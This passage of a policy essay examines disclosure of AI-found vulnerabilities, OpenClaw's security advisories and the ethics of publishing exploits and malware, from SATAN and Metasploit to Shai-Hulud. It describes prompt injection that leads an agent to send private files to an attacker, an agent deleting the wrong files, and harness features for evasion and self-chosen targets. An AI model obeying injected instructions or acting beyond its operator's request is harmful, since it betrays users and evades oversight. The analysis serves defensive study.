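OpenAI and the security firm Trail of Bits supplied engineers along with the findings. In the first week of their joint programme, the engineers submitted 64 pull requests to 19 projects, according to Trail of Bits' *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026). OpenAI says the engineers check each finding before a maintainer sees it, then help write the patch. Trail of Bits later listed 2,036 potential bugs across 70 codebases. Projects had merged fixes for 466 (about 23%), and fixes for another 213 were awaiting a decision. That is a much better rate than Glasswing's, but it took a lot of skilled labour. Anthropic took the opposite approach in October. *Anthropic Fast-Tracks AI Bug Reports to OSS Maintainers* (Kovacs, 2026) describes a scanner that sends unreviewed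 reports to open-source projects that opt in, which is faster but leaves all the sorting to the maintainers.

AI can write patches too, but not yet reliably enough to close the gap. In *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet asked two models from the first half of 2026 to repair six severe and complicated flaws. They rarely produced a complete fix that left the rest of the program working as before, and often blocked some routes to the flaw but missed others. Stronger models have come out since, and most bugs are simpler than these six, so the result is best read as a reason to have an expert review such patches before they are merged.

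If a volunteer team can fix five flaws a week and receives 200 reports on one day, each with a 90-day deadline, it will fix about 64 in time. If the finder then publishes the details on schedule, attackers will learn about the other 136, even though the team did not stall. Waiting much longer is also dangerous, because an attacker with a similar model may find the same flaws. Users also have little time to protect themselves once a flaw is public. Tenable's *Why Early Visibility Matters*, which covers vulnerabilities from January 2024 to September 2025, found a median of five days from disclosure to exploitation among those that attackers were known to have used. A finder with hundreds of reports would do better to send the worst ones first, each with a tested patch, and hold back the rest until the maintainers can handle them.

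### Flaws in an agent: OpenClaw's record

Coordinated disclosure assumes that the software has a flaw, that somebody can fix it, that the fix will reach users, and that a deadline will stop the person responsible from stalling. A bug in an agent's harness can meet all four conditions. OpenClaw is the best test case, since Segal and colleagues counted 629 reviewed advisories for it by 23 September, more than for any other project in GitHub's database.

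*A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* (Suwansathit, Zhang and Gu, 2026) traces 73 advisories to a coordinated audit between 31 January and 16 February. Another 150 followed in the next twelve days, while the project was still merging patches for the earlier ones, and 247 more by 15 April. Steinberger wrote on OpenClaw's blog that an advisory used to mean stopping everything to reproduce the problem, fix it and publish, and that this stopped working at fifteen reports a day. Volunteers, most of them with day jobs, began sharing the work, and companies including Nvidia and Tencent lent engineers.

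Much of the work was deciding whether a report described a flaw at all. By 30 April the project had received 1,309 reports, published 535 as advisories and closed 746 as invalid. It rejected 95 of the 109 reports marked "critical". Some of these described only the agent's ability to run commands, which it is meant to do. The maintainers wrote a file called SECURITY.md that defines whom the agent should trust, and they cite it when they close a report.

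This meant the project judged complaints about itself. An outside audit offers some reassurance. ClawBeat's *OpenClaw Completes Security Audit* (2026) reports that in September Trail of Bits confirmed 24 vulnerabilities, two of high severity and none critical. But the audit followed months of repairs, so it does not show that the project was right to reject so many reports in the spring. Some early flaws were serious. Of the 121 advisories on OpenClaw's gateway, which controls who may instruct the agent, Suwansathit and colleagues classed 7 as critical and 47 as high. Li and colleagues describe one flaw, rated 9.9 out of 10, that let a program connecting to the gateway declare itself an administrator without being checked.

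The project could fix such flaws, and outsiders helped. Fort, in *AISLE Becomes the #1 Source for OpenClaw Security Disclosures*, wrote that his company's AI system had found and helped fix 15 by mid-February. Many later bugs resembled earlier ones. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes*, wrote search rules based on 229 OpenClaw advisories and tested them on 217 later ones. The rules caught 67% or 75% of the later flaws, depending on the search tool, while the tools' standard rules caught 22% or 14%. A maintainer who had searched for similar bugs after each early report could have found many of the later ones before anyone reported them, although the rules also raised many false alarms.

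Getting the fixes to operators was harder. A company that runs its own service can patch it for every customer at once, but OpenClaw runs on the operator's machine and stays vulnerable until someone updates it. Li and colleagues cite checks from late March in which more than 500,000 copies were reachable from the internet, and attackers could take over more than 15,000 of them through known flaws. They also classified more than 50 derivatives of OpenClaw, each of which had to adopt the fixes separately. An agent that has rewritten its own code may be even harder to update, because the official patch may not work on the changed code.

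Operators may not hear about a flaw promptly either. Many security tools watch for new entries in CVE, the public catalogue of numbered vulnerabilities, but as Socket points out, a maintainer can publish an advisory on GitHub without going through CVE. An outside company, VulnCheck, supplied the entry in GCVE's *CVE-2026-28464* (2026), which links to OpenClaw's own advisory. GitHub bases its automatic alerts on advisories it has reviewed, and Segal and colleagues found that recent advisories waited an average of about 20 days for review. An operator who relies on those alerts could easily learn of a flaw after attackers have begun to use it.

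A disclosure deadline works on a vendor that has customers and a reputation to lose. It worked on OpenClaw, where the publicity attracted volunteers and corporate help. The developer of an abandoned weekend project might not read the report, and publication would then warn operators without producing a fix. The finder therefore has little reason to wait the full 90 days and should publish a way to reduce the risk, such as switching off the affected tool. Developers can make this situation less likely at release by turning on GitHub's private reporting form, stating which versions will receive fixes, and having the agent notify its operator when a security update is available. These steps take an afternoon, so it is reasonable to expect them even from the developer of a small project.

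### Dangers that no patch removes

An agent can do harm even when its code works as the developer intended. Li, Li and Li (2026), in *Defensible Design for OpenClaw*, give the example of an agent that misreads a vague request and deletes the wrong files, with no attacker involved. An attacker can also cause harm without exploiting a bug. If an agent can read private files, take in text from strangers and send messages, it may obey an instruction hidden in a web page and send the files to the attacker. Li and colleagues trace this to the agent's architecture, which does not firmly separate instructions from data.

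Developers and their critics disagree about which dangers are flaws and which are part of the design. In February, twenty researchers reported in *Agents of Chaos* that they had attacked six OpenClaw agents for two weeks and made them fail in various serious ways. Steinberger objected that the researchers had disabled the safeguards and that OpenClaw was built for one trusted person per agent. Anyone else who shares an agent also shares its access, he said, and "That is the design, not a hidden auth bug." His objection to the set-up was reasonable, but a developer who decides what counts as a flaw can exclude awkward problems. A fairer test is whether the developer could remove the danger and keep the agent useful for its purpose. A sandbox that is off by default counts as a flaw under this test, because the developer could turn it on, so the ordinary disclosure norm should apply to it.

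When a tool's danger can't be separated from its usefulness, there is nothing to fix and so no obvious person to notify. The Partnership on AI, a non-profit whose members include AI companies and research groups, called this the main obstacle to using coordinated disclosure in AI research. Its example was software that makes realistic fake video, for which the vulnerability is in human eyesight. Finding the right person is also hard because anyone can claim to be working on a defence, checking such claims takes effort, and asking around reveals that the technology exists.

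The principle in dri.es' essay, that responsibility follows control, suggests a way to choose: tell those who could still change the outcome.

- A model provider can test the agent before release, watch for its patterns of use and suspend abusive accounts. None of this works if the agent runs on downloaded weights.
- A hosting company can prepare limits if the agent rents servers or starts copies of itself.
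- A website or messaging service that the agent will use heavily can adjust its limits on automated accounts, or tell the developer that it forbids them.
- Governments can reach many companies at once, and national response teams accept reports from strangers. They are worth contacting about a danger that no single company can handle, which will rarely describe a hobbyist's agent.

Most releases don't need advance notice. Another harness with the usual tools gives nobody much to prepare for, and thousands of such notices would make the few important ones hard to find. When a developer has reason to give notice, a patch can't mark the end of the waiting period, so the developer should name a date at the start. The Partnership on AI calls this timed release. Two or three weeks would let a provider run tests, and the developer could extend the period if a recipient described a specific safeguard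 it was building. An open-ended wait would let any company on the list block a possible competitor.

### The joint statement on cryptography

In a joint statement on 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI said that researchers at each company, while testing unreleased models, had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet (Anthropic, 2026). The companies had promptly told the US government and consulted it on what to disclose and when. They decided not to publish the findings and restricted access to them. They named no algorithms and withheld their methods and the exact dates of discovery.

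Nobody can patch a weakness in an algorithm's mathematics, but users can switch to the newer "post-quantum" standards, which are designed to resist quantum computers. The companies said that these standards rely on different mathematics and do not share the weaknesses. Users can therefore protect themselves without knowing what is wrong with the old algorithms. Switching is slow, however, and even these two companies, which brought their plans forward by years, do not expect to finish until the first half of 2027. When Anthropic found weaknesses in a proposed signature scheme called HAWK and in a reduced version of the AES cipher in July, it described them in detail because they affected no system in use.

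Secrecy caused harm. Caputo, Pantazi and Kay (2026) recount in *The world is not ending* that Anthropic published a separate, theoretical attack on Monday of that week, the National Security Agency called for an urgent switch on Wednesday, and even security experts struggled to judge the danger. Cryptocurrency prices plunged. Johnson (2026) writes in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’* that the lack of detail left room for rumours that the most common forms of encryption were already broken. The reassuring statement came only on Saturday.

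An individual could not do most of what the companies did. Government officials took the companies' calls and issued matching statements. People took the warning seriously without seeing any evidence because two rival laboratories had reached the same kind of result and the government vouched for it, whereas a stranger who announced a secret flaw in the internet's encryption would not seem credible. The companies could also make rediscovery harder by tightening the safeguards on their own models, which an independent developer cannot influence. They lost little by keeping the method secret, since publishing it was not their business, but a developer whose project is a program would have to withhold the program itself.

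Some of the procedure carries over. A developer who finds something serious can report it to a national response team before telling anyone else, and can later publish the protective steps without the method. The developer can also post a cryptographic hash of the full write-up, a short fingerprint that doesn't reveal the text but can later prove that it existed on that date. This secures credit for the discovery, which removes one of the more common reasons for publishing in a hurry. The confused week in December also suggests stating in the first announcement which systems are not affected.

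### Reporting flaws in AI systems, and protection for those who do

Security teams know how to handle a bug that exposes passwords, but they are less prepared for a report that an agent deletes files when its instructions are vague, or that a certain phrase makes a model drop its restrictions. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre et al., 2025) proposes a standard form for reporting AI flaws, disclosure programmes at AI companies that accept more than security bugs, and a shared centre that passes each report to everyone it concerns. It argues for the centre because a trick that works on one company's model often works on others.

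That argument is stronger for agents, because a single failure may involve the model, the harness, a downloaded skill and the operator's settings, and the person who notices it often can't tell which is at fault. A centre could send the report to all the parties and let them sort it out. It would also need to protect small projects from the flood of reports that OpenClaw experienced, or it would deliver more reports to people who can't handle the ones they have.

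People who test AI systems also run legal risks, and may lose their accounts for breaking the terms of service. A safe harbour is a promise, by a company or in law, not to punish good-faith testing that follows stated rules. In 2024, Longpre and others asked AI companies for two such promises, not to sue researchers and not to suspend their accounts. In January 2026, HackerOne, which runs bug-reporting programmes for other companies, published standard wording that companies can adopt to authorise good-faith research on their AI systems.

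Such wording covers only what the adopting company controls. OpenClaw's licence already lets anyone take the code apart on their own computer. But a realistic test also sends requests to a model provider and perhaps messages through WhatsApp, and OpenClaw's developer can't waive those companies' rules. The provider's promise therefore matters more to a tester than the developer's.

Legal protection for security researchers is uneven. Since 2022 the US Justice Department has told federal prosecutors not to charge good-faith security research under the main hacking statute, but this policy does not stop private lawsuits. Portugal went further in December 2025 and exempted such research from punishment in its cybercrime law, provided that the researcher reports the flaw promptly, does no damage and does not profit beyond normal pay. Both measures concern security flaws, so they apply more clearly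 to a vulnerability in OpenClaw's gateway than to an agent's bad judgement. They also protect people who look for flaws and report them, so a developer who releases a dangerous agent to the public to prove that it can be built would get little protection from either.

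## Dual-use tools and published exploit code

Once a fix is available for a flaw, the finder still has to decide whether to publish working code that exploits the flaw. The norm in computer security is permissive. Researchers post proof-of-concept exploits to show that a vulnerability is real, and anyone can download programs that find and exploit weaknesses in a network. Such software is dual-use, meaning that it can be used for legitimate work as well as for attacks. Penetration testers, whom companies pay to break into their systems and report how they did it, need much the same tools as criminals.

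Arguments about dual-use tools depend on uplift, which is how much a release adds to what a malicious or careless person could already do. Supporters of publication think the uplift is usually small and that defenders gain more than attackers. Most arguments on both sides go back to disputes over two tools, SATAN and Metasploit.

### SATAN and Metasploit

Dan Farmer became interested in security when the Morris worm hit his university, and he later worked for CERT and for Sun Microsystems. At Sun he was allowed to try to break into thousands of the company's machines. Farmer told Farrow (2014), in *Interview with Dan Farmer*, that he once got into the workstations of the chief executive and 49 of the 50 vice-presidents, after asking permission. In 1993 he and the Dutch programmer Wietse Venema published a paper on improving a site's security by breaking into it. The paper mentioned a program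 that would automate the search for weaknesses, which they released in April 1995 as SATAN, the Security Administrator Tool for Analyzing Networks.

SATAN examined the machines on a network, listed the well-known problems it found and supplied a tutorial on how to fix each one. It did not exploit any of them. In *What SATAN Is* (1995), the developers admitted that the program was a "two-edged sword", but argued that intruders had used these flaws for years and already had more intrusive tools. They also had such tools themselves, but chose not to give them away.

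Newspapers were alarmed anyway. According to *Quotes about SATAN*, a collection of reactions, the Oakland Tribune compared the release to "randomly mailing automatic rifles to 5,000 addresses", and the San Jose Mercury compared it to rocket launchers. Farmer had recently become head of security at Silicon Graphics, which offered to turn SATAN into a product or let him release it only to its customers. The company wanted him to drop it if he accepted neither offer, and he left the company instead.

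Brown (1995), in *California biker lets Satan ride out on the Internet*, pointed out that others had already published every flaw SATAN looked for, but the information was hard to find and collate, and in practice only dedicated administrators knew where to look. A tool that contains no secrets can therefore still provide uplift, because it gathers scattered knowledge and makes it usable by someone who doesn't understand it. Brown also noted that misuse was limited because SATAN ran only on Unix, which was seldom found outside universities and large companies.

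The predicted catastrophe did not happen. One administrator said that a SATAN scan stood out in the target's log file "like a rock concert". But nobody measured how many administrators fixed their systems because of SATAN, or how many intruders used it, so its history weakens the newspapers' predictions more than it supports the developers' case.

Metasploit went further because it breaks into the target system. In 2003, HD Moore was a penetration tester at a small security firm. He recalled in *Metasploit and Money* (Moore, 2010) that the exploits people posted online were mostly useless for professional work. They relied on fixed memory addresses that suited only one version of the target and came with little explanation of how to adapt them. Moore's framework separated the exploit from the payload, the code that runs once the exploit has got in and might open a remote command line. The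 user picks a target, an exploit and a payload, and the framework assembles the attack.

Version 1.0 came out in October 2003 with 11 exploits. Version 2.0 followed six months later with 19 exploits and 27 payloads. That made up to 513 combinations, although a payload for one operating system won't run on another. Anyone who added an exploit could reuse existing payloads instead of writing new ones. Most people ignored the first version or told Moore it was a terrible idea. Experienced exploit writers dismissed the second as a "script kiddie tool", using an insult for attackers who run other people's programs without understanding them.

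Moore also had a political motive. In Assured's *Five Minutes With* (2025), he said that software vendors were then pushing to make publishing exploits a crime, and that soon only rich companies would have been able to afford testing tools. He wanted exploits to be "high-quality, trustworthy, free, and boring". The security company Rapid7 bought Metasploit in 2009 and kept the framework free. About three years later, the installer had roughly 65,000 unique downloads in a typical month, according to TechTarget's *Metasploit Review*.

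Moore also waited before adding exploits for flaws he had found himself. He told Koziol, in *HD Moore on Security*, that about 60 days usually passed between his report to the vendor and the public advisory. He then waited another 30 days before adding the exploit to Metasploit, which gave users time to install a patch. But in August 2012 the project included an exploit for a flaw in Java before Oracle, which maintains Java, had a patch ready. Moore defended this by saying that nearly all recent Metasploit exploits for browsers and similar programs came from attacks already under way.

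### The case for and against publication

The most common argument for publishing exploit code is that attackers already know what it would tell them. Leyden (2003), in *Slammer*, quotes a version from David Litchfield, a British researcher who had found many database flaws. When a vendor releases a patch, a skilled person can compare the old program with the new one, find the changed code within minutes and soon write an exploit. Litchfield thought thousands of people could do this. If so, withholding an exploit after the patch keeps it from defenders but not from the most capable attackers. The argument barely applies to people who can't write an exploit, because withholding it does keep it from them, at least until someone else publishes one.

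Supporters also say that defenders learn from working code. An administrator can use it to test whether a machine is vulnerable, and companies that make intrusion detectors can check that their products detect the attack. Litchfield added that programmers dismiss warnings about dangerous code until they see what an attacker can do with it. These benefits mostly go to people with the time and skill to use the code. The HITB conference talk *Offensive Security Tooling is Great, Here is a Defender Telling You Why* credits published tools with helping the "more mature detection community". A dentist's office has no detection team, though it may benefit later through the products it buys.

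A third argument, familiar from the early days of Bugtraq, is that publication makes vendors act, since a working exploit is hard to deny. But a finder can send the exploit to the vendor privately. Once a patch exists, publication puts pressure on the owners of vulnerable machines instead, which helps only if they respond.

Critics doubt that they respond fast enough. Pete Lindstrom, an analyst at Spire Security, told TechTarget that a company can reduce its own risk with Metasploit while everyone's combined risk goes up, because attackers can strike before most organisations have time to patch. A simple calculation shows how this could happen. Suppose that each of 1,000 organisations has a 10% chance of a break-in during a year, and that somebody then publishes an attack tool. Organisations that test themselves and repair what they find cut their risk to 5%, while the rest see theirs rise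 to 12%. If 100 organisations do the testing, the expected number of break-ins goes from 100 to

100 × 0.05 + 900 × 0.12 = 113.

If 300 do it, the total falls to 99. These invented figures show that every user of a tool can be safer while the public as a whole is worse off, and that the result depends heavily on how many defenders act.

Joshua Corman, then at the internet company Akamai, summed up the critics' worry about skill as "HD Moore's Law", the idea that casual attackers grow more powerful at the rate that Metasploit does. Mike Rothman, an analyst at Securosis, accepted this but credited Metasploit with setting a minimum standard, since a company that can't withstand an attack anyone can download is in serious trouble. He also thought it had helped a lot of bad people. Marcus Ranum of Tenable had once been sure that Metasploit increased risk, but came to see attackers and defenders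 as evolving together, with each new tool forcing owners to harden their systems. He doubted that anybody knew enough to say whether the hardening outweighed the added risk.

### Litchfield's code in the Slammer worm

Litchfield faced the question himself in January 2003. In May 2002, while testing a German bank's security, he had found that an overlong message to Microsoft's SQL Server database would overwrite part of its memory and let the sender run code. He reported this to Microsoft, which released a patch in July and agreed that he could discuss the flaw at the Black Hat conference. There, having met every requirement of coordinated disclosure, he demonstrated and published an exploit and warned that the next big worm could use the flaw.

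Slammer appeared on 25 January and infected about 75,000 systems. It spread so fast that its traffic blocked networks, even though it had no destructive payload. The emergency call system in Washington state went down as a result, and staff switched to pen and paper.

Four days later, in *Re*, a message to the Bugtraq mailing list, Litchfield (2003) confirmed that the worm's author had used his code as a template. The worm contained the same memory addresses, the same short jump and the same eight filler instructions in the same place. The rest differed because Litchfield's code opened a remote command line and the worm did not. He judged that the worm's author clearly knew how to write such an exploit, and that having his code "probably saved them around 20 or so minutes".

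Litchfield had an obvious interest in a low figure, but the evidence supports his view of the worm author's skill, since the author had to write the part that made the worm spread. His estimate of twenty minutes saved applies only to attackers who could already write the exploit. The published code would have given anyone else an exploit they couldn't have written. No one can tell, either, whether this author would have started without a template.

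The episode still shook Litchfield. He wrote that a future worm might kill people by disabling emergency services, and that he didn't want to feel he had contributed. He was due to present another Microsoft flaw at Black Hat in February and no longer knew whether to publish the code, or even discuss the flaw in public. Fisher (2003), in *Slammer Worm Raises Bigger Security Questions*, reported that Litchfield received more than 100 replies, all asking him to continue. Seven correspondents said that proof-of-concept code had helped them get a better budget. Litchfield first told Fisher that he would probably decide case by case, and publish code only after a grace period. By 5 February he had decided that his company would keep publishing full details.

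None of the hundred replies dissented, but they are weak evidence of wider agreement because they came from readers of a mailing list devoted to publishing vulnerabilities. Those readers were unlikely to include the operators of Washington's emergency call system.

Litchfield's later figures are awkward for his side of the argument. In *The Inside Story of SQL Slammer* (2010), he estimated that nine out of ten SQL Servers lacked the patch before the worm and only one in ten lacked it immediately afterwards, a rough guess based on penetration tests and similar work. If he was even approximately right, most owners had not patched after nearly six months of public exploit code, but did so within days of the worm. The published code may still have persuaded some of the tenth who patched early. In 2003 Litchfield had asked who had patched and why, and said the patching problem could not be solved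 without that information.

### Measuring what early exploits do

The most substantial attempt to answer with data is Cyentia Institute's *Prioritization to Prediction*, whose seventh volume appeared in 2021. Kenna Security, which sells software for deciding which flaws to fix first, commissioned the study and supplied most of the data. The study used scans and repair records from nearly 500 organisations, covering 13 million machines and other assets, and attack detections from the security company Fortinet and other sources. It examined 59,695 vulnerabilities listed in the CVE catalogue between 2017 and 2020.

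One study tested three hypotheses about what happens when exploit code comes out before the patch. Early code might lead organisations to repair their systems sooner, help defenders detect attacks sooner, or help attackers attack sooner.

Organisations, however, took longer to fix a flaw when the exploit came before the patch, averaging 63 days compared with 53 when the patch came first. Signatures, the patterns that security products use to recognise an attack, also tended to appear later, while attacks came an average of 98 days earlier. Among the flaws that attackers used, those with published exploit code saw nearly 15 times as much attack activity as those without, across six times as many organisations. Cyentia concluded that releasing exploits before patches harms defenders, and tentatively that releasing them at any time does too.

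The direction of the result is plausible, but the figures are weaker than they look. Cyentia Institute's *Prioritization to Prediction, Vol. 6*, based on 473 vulnerabilities from 2019, found a shift of only 47 days. The report advises readers not to dwell on the exact number, because the gap grows with the length of time examined. The slower repairs may also reflect late patches, since Cyentia counted from the day a flaw entered the catalogue and an organisation can't install a patch before the vendor releases it.

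A larger difficulty is that sensors record only attacks they can recognise. For 17% of the vulnerabilities, they recorded an attack on the first day a signature was in use, which suggests that some attacks had gone unnoticed before then. If published code helps a security company write a signature sooner, attacks will appear in the records earlier even if they didn't start earlier. Cyentia replies that these first-day detections made up less than 0.2% of all recorded activity, and that signatures came later on average when exploits came first. Detection is therefore unlikely to explain the whole shift, but published code could still have led to better signatures for some flaws, which caught attacks that cruder signatures would have missed.

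The study also can't separate the effect of publishing an exploit from the reasons people had for writing it. Cyentia's percentages imply that attackers used 20% of the vulnerabilities with published code (1.3 out of 6.5) and about 2.6% of those without (2.4 out of 93.5). Some of that eightfold difference must come from researchers and criminals choosing the same attractive targets. Sometimes criminals attacked first and a researcher turned a captured sample into a public exploit, as in Moore's examples. Cyentia's claim to have ruled out every other explanation is therefore too strong. The evidence supports waiting for the patch before publishing, and probably for some weeks after it, which does defenders little harm. It is much less useful for deciding whether Litchfield should have published in August 2002, after the patch was out.

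Paul Litvak, a researcher at the Israeli company Intezer, explained in *VB2020* (2020) that very little evidence existed for either position, so he mapped which hacking groups used which free tools. He turned the tools' code into patterns and searched for them in a large database of malware. According to The Daily Swig's *Malware cartographers offer their insights* (2020), he checked 80 projects this way and added another 29 from earlier reports.

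Litvak found such code in use at every level, from ransomware gangs to government agencies. The least skilled groups pasted it in without understanding it and often forgot to remove text that identified its origin. More capable criminals adapted it. Turla, a hacking group that most researchers link to the Russian state, had used Metasploit for its initial break-ins for two years. It could have written its own tools, but if an attempt with Metasploit failed, investigators found only traces of a widely used program. Public tools therefore give uplift even to skilled attackers, because they save money and hide who is using them.

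Litvak also showed that defenders could benefit by writing signatures for popular attack libraries. Intezer used one such signature to find tools of the North Korean group Lazarus that antivirus products had almost entirely missed. His map can't show how much damage the same groups would have done with tools of their own, and he told The Daily Swig that he still lacked hard data on the benefits. He was most doubtful about all-in-one packages that contain everything an intruder needs. These were more popular with attackers than other tools and helped them more.

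### Three releases of working malware

Some people have published complete malware. Their reasons varied, and so did the results.

In August 2015 the Turkish programmer Utku Sen published Hidden Tear, a small piece of ransomware (software that encrypts a victim's files so that an attacker can demand payment for the key). He presented it as teaching material. As a precaution, it encrypted only files in a desktop folder called "test", which most computers don't have. According to Business Insider's *A security researcher created a dangerous virus for fun*, Sen also left a weakness in the encryption, hoping that amateur criminals would choose his code over something better and that he could then recover their victims' files.

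At first this worked. In Securelist's *Hidden tear and its spin offs*, a researcher at the antivirus company Kaspersky found 24 more samples based on the code. One of the first people to adapt it had simply removed the "test" folder restriction. Most of the copies were clumsy. Several tried to contact a server at example.com, an address reserved for documentation. The criminals had not fixed Sen's bugs, so victims could get their files back without paying. The researcher saw few victims but thought Hidden Tear had failed entirely in its purpose, because researchers didn't need it to understand ransomware.

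In his next project, EDA2, Sen hid a backdoor in the server program that criminals would run, so that he could retrieve the stored keys. According to Tripwire, the criminals behind a version called Magic put that program on a free hosting service, which took it down along with the keys after a complaint. The criminals then offered to help all their victims for free if Sen removed his code from GitHub and paid them three bitcoins. He withdrew both projects, but copies remained in circulation. Trend Micro's *Ransomware Recap* later described a variant of Hidden Tear with much stronger encryption.

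A user called Anna-senpai posted the source code of Mirai, their program for taking over routers and cameras, on a hacking forum (KrebsOnSecurity, 2016). Anna-senpai did not claim to be teaching anyone, and explained that the money was made and too many people were now watching. Internet providers had begun to clean up infected devices, and Mirai's maximum reach had already dropped from 380,000 to about 300,000 devices. Anna-senpai was giving away a tool that was losing its value, and the release provided cover because investigators would now have many botnets to tell apart. Within three weeks, according to Softpedia's *Mirai botnet continues to grow after source code leak* (2016), other criminals had built variants and the number of infected devices had more than doubled.

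Shai-Hulud is a worm that spreads through JavaScript packages. It steals passwords and access tokens from programmers' computers, then uses them to publish infected versions of the packages those programmers maintain on npm, the main public package library. On 12 May 2026 TeamPCP, the criminal group behind that spring's attacks, put the source code on GitHub with instructions for changing the encryption keys and the server address. SecurityWeek's *TeamPCP Ups the Game, Releases Shai-Hulud Worm’s Source Code* reports that TeamPCP also announced a joint contest with a criminal forum, offering money to whoever caused the most damage with the worm. GitHub, which allows dual-use research but not support for unlawful attacks, soon removed the code, though other users had already copied it.

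The first clone appeared within days. SecurityWeek's *First Shai-Hulud Worm Clones Emerge* describes a package called "chalk-tempalte", misspelled to exploit typing errors, which contained the worm almost unchanged with a new server and key. The attacker had not disguised the code. That package and three others from the same attacker together had about 2,600 downloads a week.

A more serious attack hit Red Hat, a large supplier of business software. According to Red Hat's *RHSB-2026-006 Supply chain compromise of @redhat-cloud-services npm packages* (2026), someone used a compromised GitHub account on 29 May to insert malicious code that ended up in 32 published packages. Red Hat identified the malware as an open-source kit descended from Shai-Hulud and found no infected code in its products. Hartman (2026), in *TeamPCP Supply Chain Campaign*, calls this the released code's first significant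 wave and adds that two days later a variant hit 57 more packages in under two hours. Security companies could not tell whether TeamPCP or a copycat was responsible. If it was TeamPCP, releasing the code made no difference to the Red Hat attack. The small clone is better evidence of uplift, because its maker apparently lacked the skill or patience to do more than change the settings.

### How these releases differ from Metasploit

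Malware and Metasploit both work as soon as someone installs them, but the releases differ in how much the user still has to decide or supply.

| Release | What the user adds | What defenders gain |
|---|---|---|
| SATAN | A separate means of breaking in | A list of their own weaknesses, with repairs |
| Metasploit | A target, an exploit and a payload | A realistic test of their own systems |
| Hidden Tear | Small edits, a server and a way to reach victims | Very little |
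| Mirai | A server | Details of a botnet already attacking them |
| Shai-Hulud | Keys and a server address | Details of an active worm's hidden functions |

A Metasploit user has to choose each target, and can choose a machine that belongs to a consenting client. Shai-Hulud, like other worms, finds its own victims, using the tokens it steals. Its code also carries out the crime itself. Penetration testers need real exploits to do their job, but a company that wants to rehearse a ransomware attack can use a program that encrypts dummy files and keeps the key. Hidden Tear would have been just as useful for teaching without its harmful part.

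The people who benefit also differ. Metasploit's users include thousands of professionals whose clients want to know how an intruder would get in, and its maintainers still correct it and decide when to add each exploit. TeamPCP promised its users prize money for causing damage. An author's stated purpose is a poor guide to a release's effect, as Sen's well-intentioned release shows, but it usually affects what the author includes. Few researchers, for example, would write instructions for connecting victims to a criminal's server. Stated purpose also matters when prosecutors charge the makers of hacking tools.

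Defenders did learn from Shai-Hulud's source code. Datadog Security Labs' *Shai-Hulud Goes Open Source* (2026) matched 19 of 22 known TeamPCP techniques to the code and found several that earlier reports had missed. One restarts the worm whenever a programmer opens an infected project in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. Another runs a background program that checks every minute whether a stolen GitHub token still works and deletes the owner's files if it doesn't. This matters because victims should normally revoke a stolen token first, but here it would be safer to disconnect the computer and remove the program before doing so. Yet Datadog's analysts could have learned all this from a private copy. Releasing the code publicly informed other defenders too, but it also gave everybody else a working worm. The release therefore fails the test that justifies publishing Metasploit, which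 is that defenders need to run the tool.

### Where agent harnesses fit

No comparable study of published agent harnesses exists, so we have to classify them by the features they share with older tools. A general harness, with a command line, a browser and a file editor, is closest to a programming language. Criminals will use it, as they use Python, but another general harness adds almost nothing to what they can already download. OpenClaw, as Steinberger first published it, belongs in this category despite its security flaws.

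The comparison with Python is imperfect because a programming language doesn't provide instructions for breaking into a database, while a capable model may, and an agent can then carry them out. Brown's observation about SATAN applies more strongly to agents, since an agent can find a public advisory, write an exploit from it and try it on a machine for someone who understands none of those steps. But this ability comes mainly from the model, and any of dozens of harnesses would let a user access it, so a developer is answerable for what a particular harness adds.

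Attack skills are the most visible addition. A harness that comes with procedures for scanning networks, exploiting known flaws and stealing passwords resembles Metasploit, and the same defence applies if penetration testers can use it on systems they have permission to test. It also resembles the all-in-one packages that worried Litvak. The same collection of skills will provide less uplift each year as models get stronger, as with the special tools in the Toronto worm.

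Limits matter more as models improve, because they determine what a capable agent does unsupervised. The largest step towards malware is letting the agent pick its own targets. An operator who has to list the machines it may attack still chooses the targets, as a Metasploit user does, but no person chooses them if the agent searches the internet for anything vulnerable. Removing the approval step before an attack also brings a harness closer to malware, as does letting it install itself on the machines it enters, in which case the norm for worms applies. A ready-made server for collecting stolen passwords has hardly any legitimate use.

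Features that hide an agent from detection are harder to judge. Metasploit has long included ways to evade antivirus software, and Moore defends them as a check on products that don't live up to their advertising. A tester may also need an agent that can avoid detection during an agreed exercise. Evasion is ordinary professional equipment in an agent restricted to a fixed list of targets, but it mostly helps criminals in an agent that chooses its own.

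Users can delete such limits as easily as a worm's stop mechanism, but there is some reason to include them. The first people to adapt Hidden Tear removed the restriction that stopped them from harming people but left in bugs they hadn't noticed, just as Litvak's least skilled groups left identifying text in borrowed code. A developer can block unlisted targets, which will stop accidents and some lazy misuse, and can add a recognisable marker to the agent's network traffic, as easy to detect as a SATAN scan. The marker may survive in copies because it doesn't hinder the user. A coding agent can now remove both in minutes if someone thinks to ask, so neither justifies releasing a harness that would be indefensible without them.

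Developers can also split a release. They can immediately publish the general harness and a scanner that reports flaws. Each exploit can follow a month after its patch, as Moore's did. If users can add skills from a public marketplace, someone else may publish the attack skills. That person then provides the uplift and should be responsible for it, unless the harness's developer promotes the skill or installs it by default.

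## When each developer decides alone

A developer who holds back an exploit for a month after the patch protects people only if nobody else publishes it sooner. Several people can often write much the same program at about the same time, and any of them can release it to the public. Whether it gets released then depends on the most optimistic of them, even if all of them are careful and mean well.

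### The unilateralist's curse

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg named this problem and gave it a simple mathematical form in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016). One of their examples is the introduction of wild rabbits to Australia, which many people there could have done in the nineteenth century. In 1859 a landowner named Thomas Austin imported a dozen or two for hunting, saying they could do little harm, and their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland.

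Auctions have a similar problem. *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* (Armstrong, 2016) notes that the winner may have paid too much, because every other bidder thought the item was worth less.

Suppose that *N* developers could each publish the same agent, and that its true value to the public, benefits minus harms, is −1. None of them knows this. Each makes an independent estimate, which equals the true value plus a random error drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and publishes if the estimate is above 0. A single developer gets it wrong only if the error is greater than 1, which has a probability of 1 − Φ(1), or about 0.16. (Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x.) The chance that at least one of *N* developers publishes is

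1 − Φ(1)^N.

For five developers this is 0.58, and for ten it is 0.82, although each of the ten is as careful as the one.

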